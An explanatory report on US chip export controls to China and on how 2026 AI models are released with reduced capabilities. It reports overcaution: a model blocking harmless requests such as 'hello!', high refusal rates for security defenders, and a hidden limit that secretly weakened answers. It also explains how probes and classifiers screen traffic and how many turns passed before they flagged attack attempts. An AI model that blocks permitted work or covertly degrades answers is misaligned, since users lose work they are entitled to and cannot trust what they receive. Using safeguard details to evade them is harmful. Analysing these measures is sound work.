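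Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the speed of the interconnect between the eight H800 chips in a server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. They work for DeepSeek and had the chips, so their figure is more reliable than the earlier press reports. Servers exchange data over a separate network, which is about four times slower than the interconnect. Nvidia had also reduced the chip's speed with 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly for AI.

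V3's design requires chips to exchange a lot of data. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of the weights belong to groups called experts, and a typical layer uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. If each chip had alternated between calculating and exchanging data, it would have spent about half its time on the exchange.

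DeepSeek's engineers reduced this cost in several ways:

- They let each token use experts on no more than four servers. The token's data crossed the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server passed it on to the right chips.
- They processed batches of text in pairs, so that the chips exchanged data for one batch while calculating for the other. This hid nearly all of the communication.
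- They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which left 15% fewer for calculation.
- They avoided splitting single calculations across several chips, a common method that relies heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed.
- They sent data to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the amount.

It is hard to say how much of this made up for the export restriction. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server. The network between servers would have been a bottleneck for H100s too, and hiding communication behind calculation helps on any cluster of this kind. Nobody can tell how much time DeepSeek lost to the weaker chip without a comparable run on H100s, but the loss was evidently small enough for the company to train a competitive model.

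V3 is also evidence about only one kind of weakening, a slower connection between chips. The H800 kept the H100's full computing power for AI. Better scheduling can hide a slow connection but can't make up for lost computing power, so DeepSeek's methods would have helped much less on H20s, whose computing power was cut.

The number of chips was a harder limit to work around. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. If training speed had grown in proportion, the same run on eight times as many chips would have taken about a week. DeepSeek could have used the time saved for more experiments or a larger model. Other companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, already had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They could also copy DeepSeek's published methods, so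 better software did not necessarily narrow the gap.

A slow network also limits how quickly a model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 needs at least 14.8 milliseconds to exchange the data for each token over DeepSeek's network, so a user can get at most 67 tokens per second. On a Blackwell system that connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical maximums, but much of the difference comes from hardware that DeepSeek couldn't legally import.

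### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies could avoid the degraded chips if they found a way to use Nvidia's full versions. The most valuable of these were the Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

Some companies turned to smugglers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had concluded from trade figures that smugglers could have moved over $3 billion of advanced chips through Malaysia into China from April 2024 to June 2025. Trade figures don't track individual chips, so the real amount could be quite different. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that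 DeepSeek had several thousand Blackwell chips.

The chips remained expensive and scarce despite smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

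Renting chips abroad was easier, and for several years it appeared to be legal. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

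The largest customers could rent chips on a huge scale. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, costing more than $2.5 billion. That is about 18 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and each is more powerful. For such a company, the limits on the H800 and H20 mattered only for work it had to do inside China.

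### Traces of Blackwell in published models

Until late 2026, claims that Chinese developers had trained models on Blackwell chips came from officials and unnamed sources. In November, UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reported that the group had found traces of these chips in six open-weight models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April.

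The method relies on random numbers that survive from before the training.

1. A developer fills a new model's weights with random numbers. The software computes them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.
2. The chip divides this task among its processing units, so the position of each number in the model depends on how many units the chip has. The H100 and its relatives have 132, most Blackwell chips have 148, and those in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have 152.
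3. Training changes almost all the weights. It leaves a few untouched, such as those for characters that never occur in the training text.
4. The researchers test combinations of seeds and chip layouts until one reproduces the surviving numbers.

For example, each processing unit runs 2,048 threads (separate strands of work), so a chip with 132 units has 270,336 threads and one with 148 has 303,104. The threads fill the first positions with one number each and then start again, so the first thread's second number goes in position 270,337 on the first chip and 303,105 on the second.

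DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), then repeated the process on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from April 2026. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the other 8. An H100 reproduced none. For the older V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed. The group also examined 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method was right every time.

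Chance could not plausibly produce hundreds of exact matches, so DeepSeek almost certainly created V4-Flash's initial weights on a Blackwell chip. An AMD chip in an unusual configuration could produce the same pattern, but DePue's group ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Creating the initial weights takes a tiny fraction of the total computing time, however, and a developer could do it on one chip and train the model on others. The group wrote that the trace "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwells were also used for training. The weights also contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them, so a company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would have left the same trace as one that smuggled them.

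Outsiders have checked the work only in part. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but did not name the researchers. Soha cites an analysis from two days after publication, which found that the group's public files covered only five sets of weights and that no outside team had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

The group also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These numbers depend on guesses about how long the runs lasted and how efficiently the chips worked, and the group said it was not confident in them.

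The method cannot distinguish degraded chips from full versions in the H100's generation, because the H800, H100 and H200 all have 132 processing units and leave the same trace. The V3 result is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s, but it would be equally consistent with the use of smuggled H100s.

Some Chinese developers seem not to have had Blackwell chips. The newest models that DePue's group examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun still had the older trace.

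### Chinese chips

Chinese companies could also buy chips from domestic makers, above all Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025. He expected this figure to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips faster.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system that links 384 of its Ascend chips. DeepSeek had been running V3 on groups of up to 144 H800s, so the Huawei system gave Chinese companies a domestic substitute for the H800 in inference.

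Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly because the Chinese government wanted it to. But American officials claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used in its report on V3 but did not name them for V4. A few developers have gone further. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips that it developed itself, though this is only the company's own claim.

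### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July the US government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, including hidden ways to track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and sales did not recover.

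President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). The United States had thus moved from having chips weakened for China to allowing the sale of a full version that was one generation old.

The Commerce Department turned this decision into its case-by-case licensing rule of January 2026. Financial Express (2026) lists the main conditions:

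- The exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- A company may send China and Macau no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States for use there.
- The Chinese buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

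The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collected its fee as an import tariff. The cap on volume addressed a weakness of the earlier rules, which limited how powerful each chip could be but not how many a customer could buy. But the cap was generous, at half of Nvidia's American sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

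Chinese companies wanted the H200, but government officials worried that imports would slow the development of domestic chips. At emergency meetings in December 2025, officials discussed making companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips with every H200. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials would let companies import limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for inference. This would have given Chinese developers foreign chips for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and kept the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

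### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA. That is almost 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each H200 has about the same computing power as one of those chips. The United States had approved sales to about ten companies. Several large ones had each received about 10,000 H200s, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

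On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined power of linked data centres and also covers access through intermediaries. DeepSeek's cluster for V3, at 32 million TPP, would have been well over it.

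The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres. Data centres that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. This gives the United States some control over hardware after the sale, which it lacked with the A800 and H800. However, this control depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and a company that uses enough intermediaries may escape notice. The bureau also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list and confirms that the rule took effect on November 19.

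The bureau now says its 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, which contradicts its earlier advice that computing services were exempt. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. Companies may therefore challenge the rule. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Tencent has an interest in opposing the rule, but his reaction suggests Chinese developers relied heavily on rented chips.

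The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the H200. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Two explanations are plausible. Beijing was blocking most of the chips, so further deliveries might only have added to the pile in Hong Kong. Nvidia was also under pressure from American lawmakers over sales to China, and it set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's announcement. That pressure explains the timing better, because Beijing had been holding back the H200 for almost a year, yet Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the previous quarter.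 But Beijing's restrictions had made the business much less valuable. Those sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, so the company would lose little by giving them up.

The halt may not end all sales to China, since Kress's statement covered only the licensed Hopper products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and comply with the export rules.

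In the encryption and GPS cases, the US government gave up its own restrictions. It also relaxed its rule on the H200, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

### The dispute over the effect

Critics of the sales argue that the degraded chips helped China build advanced AI. Their best evidence is V3, a model that DeepSeek trained on chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument about the H20, pointing to its fast memory, which suits the inference that developers now use to improve their models.

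Defenders argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology and take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, warned that a ban could benefit Chinese competitors. Chinese officials seem to agree, since they restricted imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies wanted it. DeepSeek's V4 also fits the argument, if the company really did return to Nvidia's chips to train it after adapting it to run on Huawei's.

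The disagreement depends partly on why Chinese chipmakers sell so few chips. If Huawei has spare capacity, every H200 that enters China may replace a Huawei sale. But it seems more likely for now that Huawei can already sell everything it makes, in which case an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking anything from Huawei. McGuire's estimates suggest that Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's, and the price of an H200 server on the unofficial market tripled in a year, which is hard to explain if Chinese buyers had enough good alternatives.

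Software gives the defenders a better argument over the long term. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips have less reason to fix the problems in Huawei's software, which improves slowly without many users. This could hold Huawei back even if it sells every chip it makes. But the Chinese government can counteract this by telling companies which chips to use, as it reportedly did with DeepSeek.

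The available estimates suggest that China is much further behind in chips than in models:

| Measure | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production of computing power compared with Nvidia's (McGuire) | 2025 | 5% |
| The same comparison (McGuire's forecast) | 2026 | 4% |
| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from licensed Hopper sales to China | August to October 2026 | 2% |
| V4's lag behind the best models (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

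The first three figures exaggerate China's shortage because they leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and the many chips Nvidia sold to China in earlier years. The lag in the last row is DeepSeek's own assessment of its model, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests the real gap was larger. But even a one-year lag would be small compared with the large difference in chip supply, probably partly because of efficient software and access to Blackwells.

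Whether the degraded chips held China back also depends on which policy they are compared with. If Nvidia had been allowed to sell the H100 to China, DeepSeek could probably have filled its network with 16,384 of them, so the restrictions slowed DeepSeek down. If the United States had blocked all sales of advanced chips to China after October 2022, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on older, smuggled or rented ones. Nvidia sold the H800 for only about seven months, but DeepSeek was still using it to train a leading model more than a year after the United States banned further sales.

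## How are AI models released with reduced capabilities?

In 2026, developers limited what their released models could do in three ways. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models intact, but safeguards in the public service refuse dangerous requests or send them to a weaker model. Anthropic also tried, during training, to make Claude Opus 4.7 worse at hacking. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Tencent filtered material on hacking out of the training data for models that anyone can download. In a hacking test run by Moonshot, its filtered model solved 81.0% of the problems, while a similar unfiltered model solved 90.5%.

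### One request to Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describe what happens when a user asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it.

1. A probe checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic.
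2. If the probe flags the conversation, a classifier examines it. The classifier is a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.
3. In Anthropic's own apps, the system passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer.
4. Opus 4.8 either answers or refuses, since it has safeguards of its own.
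5. The conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. Fable 5 may then fall back again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

Running a second language model on every message would take a lot of computing power. The probe uses numbers that Fable 5 already computes, so the system needs the classifier only for suspicious traffic.

When a request is blocked, programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason, unless they have switched on the fallback. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The system can also stop an answer partway through. For some subjects, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if the system blocks it before Fable 5 writes anything. This makes it more expensive for attackers to try thousands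 of phrasings until one gets through.

Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers mainly on long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these are the most useful for large-scale attacks. In one test, Mythos 5 made 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, but after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the stronger model had often done some of the work by then.

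### What the public version lacks

Mythos 5, which lacks these classifiers, costs the same as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. So unlike IBM with its slow printer, Anthropic is not using the weaker version to charge different customers different prices.

Anthropic published cyber scores only for Mythos 5. It reasoned that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tests, because the classifiers consistently send the work there. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore roughly what the public loses:

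| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw and using it to write to the computer's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of the steps completed in attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Writing a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models reproduce known flaws almost equally well, but Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. So the safeguards mainly withhold the last and hardest steps of an attack. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

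Anthropic can widen or narrow this gap by choosing a different fallback model. It now sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8, perhaps because Opus 5 is better at hacking.

Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's full biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

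### Wrongly blocked requests

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected at launch. How often a particular user is affected depends on what they use the model for. A biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly at launch, because Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", while someone who uses it to write letters may never see one.

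Some blocks had no obvious connection to danger. Mike Famulare, who studies disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back at the start of essentially every session in Anthropic's programming tool. In his example, he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This is one user's report, but it shows that a product with a low average block rate can still hardly work for some people.

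The fallback also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations tried to test Fable 5 before the US directive of June 2026 took it off the market. In every case, the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who overlooked this would have been measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

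One of the original limits was invisible to users. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards, so Fable 5 gave less effective answers to requests for help with such work. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune (2026) reported a wide backlash, including from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the limit "appalling" because Anthropic had imposed it in an underhand way.

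Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The hidden limit had affected few people, but like the buyers of TEA1 radios, they couldn't know that they needed a substitute.

### The revised biology safeguards

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked so much biology work at first. Biology is difficult to police because the same work can help or harm people. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

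The first classifier blocked clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve harmful or harmless purposes, and a large safety margin of requests that were almost certainly harmless. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

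Anthropic introduced the new classifier in August, two months after the launch. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new version still catches nearly everything dangerous, most of the biology requests that the old one blocked must have been harmless by Anthropic's standard. But the 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it can't be used to work out how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

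Patients can now ask about their lab results, and doctors get more help with clinical questions. But virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research. The company has set up a separate programme to give verified life scientists access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

Anthropic has also loosened the cyber safeguards. It says Fable 5.1, released in September, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Defenders need to find flaws before fixing them, but attackers benefit from the same searches.

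### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also screens requests to its public models, but it trains a separate version for some of its vetted users. It set up this system for its previous generation of models in August 2026, under a programme for security professionals called Daybreak:

| Who has access | Model | Limits on cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| The public | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI screens requests, and the model refuses some itself |
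| Daybreak Blue members | GPT-5.6 Sol | No screening, but the model still refuses some requests |
| Daybreak Red members | GPT-5.6-Cyber | The model refuses far fewer requests and has extra training in writing exploits |

The middle level shows that the public model has two separate limits. OpenAI can switch off the screening for a trusted customer, but the model will still refuse some requests because that tendency is in its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* gives the example of a customer who wants to test the defences of a live system, which GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to do even without the screening. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to accept such work.

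OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and the public model on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways to get around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them and the public model 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI designed this test to measure how often a model agrees to help, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that the public model lacks the skill. The safeguards also got in the way of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models.

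The arrangement continues in the next generation with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained further for authorised security research, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Its first users include Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, but outsiders have verified little of this so far.

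GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Moonshot's comparison lists the ordinary Astra at 42.4% on the same test, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two companies may have run the test differently. Moonshot's table also labels Astra as having a fallback, but a model that handed exploit requests to a weaker one would be unlikely to score so well. If the figures are comparable, Astra has most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, and the public version is weaker mainly because of its safeguards.

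Vetted users of GPT-6 Cyber still face limits. OpenAI monitors how they use the model, checks whether it does only what the user is authorised to do, and restricts requests that could seriously damage essential services. By default, requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved.

### Weakening a model in training: Claude Opus 4.7

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill. Anthropic said it had tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model than Fable 5, so that the model would be worse at hacking but just as good at everything else. This is hard because writing exploits requires much the same understanding of code as repairing flaws.

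Testing whether it worked would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model that Anthropic had trained normally. A comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, isn't enough. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as more capable in general, so it would probably be better at hacking even if Opus 4.7 had been trained normally.

The scores of Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, have more than one possible explanation. Opus 4.8 reproduced almost as many known flaws as Mythos Preview (78.1% against 83.1%), but it wrote a working Firefox exploit in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have suppressed exploit writing in particular, or Opus 4.8 could equally be a weaker model in general, which manages the easy steps of an attack and fails at the hard ones. It is also unclear from the scores whether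 Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 in the same way as Opus 4.7.

Scores like these are therefore weak evidence that the effort had any effect. Anthropic used other measures besides training for its later models. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, and security professionals who need more help must apply for verification.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Classifiers can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own computers can leave them out.

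Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general programming skills. Moonshot's own hacking test requires a model to find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. The Indian Express reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on this test, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. A reader would need the same comparison for Opus 4.7.

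K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking skill but did not reverse it. One reason may be that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If it filtered only the additional training material, the new model would have kept the hacking knowledge already in K3. Another possible reason is that a model with strong general programming skills can work out many attacks on its own. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told the journalists Ding and Anderson that filtering was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

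Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as promised, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains, and its two main conditions apply only to large businesses. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 to load the model. A hacker with a home computer couldn't do this, but a company, government or criminal group that can rent the chips could.

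Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the two cyber scores when the company announced them, and nobody seems to have independently tested K3.1 Pro's hacking skill since the company released the weights. An independent ranking on Agent Arena put the model first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, but it measures how well models complete ordinary tasks for users. Outsiders can now test K3.1 Pro, but they can't compare it with the unfiltered version unless Moonshot gives them that version too.

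### What a drop of 9.5 points means

The filtered model solved about a tenth fewer problems than the unfiltered one, and failed twice as often (19.0% of problems versus 9.5%). Which comparison matters more depends on how an attacker works.

An attacker who can try again loses little. If every attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time:

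1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96

If the attempts were independent, a filtered model given several attempts would do better than the unfiltered model given one. In reality, they are not independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail every time at a problem that requires it.

An attack that needs many steps in a row suffers much more. Suppose it has ten steps, the model gets one chance at each, and the chance of success equals the test score:

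Filtered: 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 12%

Unfiltered: 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 37%

The filtering would then prevent about two-thirds of the attacks that the unfiltered model could have completed. Real attacks fall between these extremes, because an attacker can retry some steps but may set off an alarm by failing at others.

The average also doesn't show which problems the model can no longer solve. Filtering may have prevented the most damaging attacks if it removed the ability to solve the hardest 9.5% of problems, but an attacker would hardly notice if the additional failures were scattered at random. If the test has only about a hundred problems, chance could account for several of the 9.5 points.

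On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% and GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 57.1%, according to IT之家. K3.1 Pro would have been the best of the three without filtering, but with filtering it came second to DeepSeek's model. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But it also means the filtering withheld rather little from an attacker who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

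K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine. If Moonshot scored the test the same way as Anthropic, its weakened model did almost as well as Mythos 5, which scored 78% in June, and far better than Opus 4.8, which scored 40%. Opus 4.8 handles such requests for Fable 5's users. An open-weight model can therefore be weaker than its maker could have made it and still give the public more capability than a rival's safeguards allow.

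### Hy4 and other Chinese releases

Tencent released its open-weight model Hy4 on November 4. The company limited the cybersecurity material in the training data to "defensive" content and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* describes the method but gives no test scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Defenders also routinely use reverse engineering and penetration testing. To offer these skills to trusted users, Tencent would have to train another version.

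Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that AI models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm". Hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

Ding and Anderson report that two other Chinese companies reduced the danger in different ways. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest Qwen model, although earlier Qwen models had been among the most downloaded in the world. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems so that they could fix these before attackers had the model.

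### China's draft export controls

China's Ministry of Commerce proposed new export controls in October 2026. As The Indian Express and Ding and Anderson describe them, the draft rules would:

- ban exports of AI technology that generates malware or alters it;
- restrict exports of AI tools that help to discover vulnerabilities;
- possibly restrict the overseas deployment of large language models that officials consider "world-leading".

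The draft mentions the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

The first two provisions are about what a technology can be used for. Most general-purpose models can find some vulnerabilities and write some malicious code, so the effect of the rules will depend on how much of this ability officials tolerate. A limit based on a hacking test would encourage AI developers to filter just enough data to score below it, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under export limits.

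A developer can't sell a weak version of an open-weight model abroad and a strong one at home, because anyone in the world can download the weights. A Chinese developer that weakens an open-weight model to comply with an export rule also weakens it for Chinese users, much as some American software companies sold 40-bit encryption to everybody.

Ding and Anderson present the weakened models as following the government's draft proposal and other official signals. But the draft itself is unlikely to have caused Moonshot to filter its data, because the ministry published it only about a week before Moonshot announced a finished model and the results of comparing it with an unfiltered one. DeepSeek needed about 57 days just for the main training run of V3, so Moonshot had probably decided to filter the data well before the draft was published. Tencent released Hy4 a few weeks after the draft,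 which also leaves little time. Moonshot and Tencent may have known what officials were planning, or they may have been reacting to the growing number of AI-assisted attacks.

Filtering out hacking data would help only with the provisions on malware and vulnerabilities. Moonshot advertises K3.1 Pro as nearly equal to the best American models in programming, with a score of 65.7% on one widely used test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. If officials define "world-leading" by general ability, filtering would not exempt such a model. Its developer would have to make it less capable overall or, like Alibaba, keep the weights private.

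## How well have the limits on reduced AI models held?

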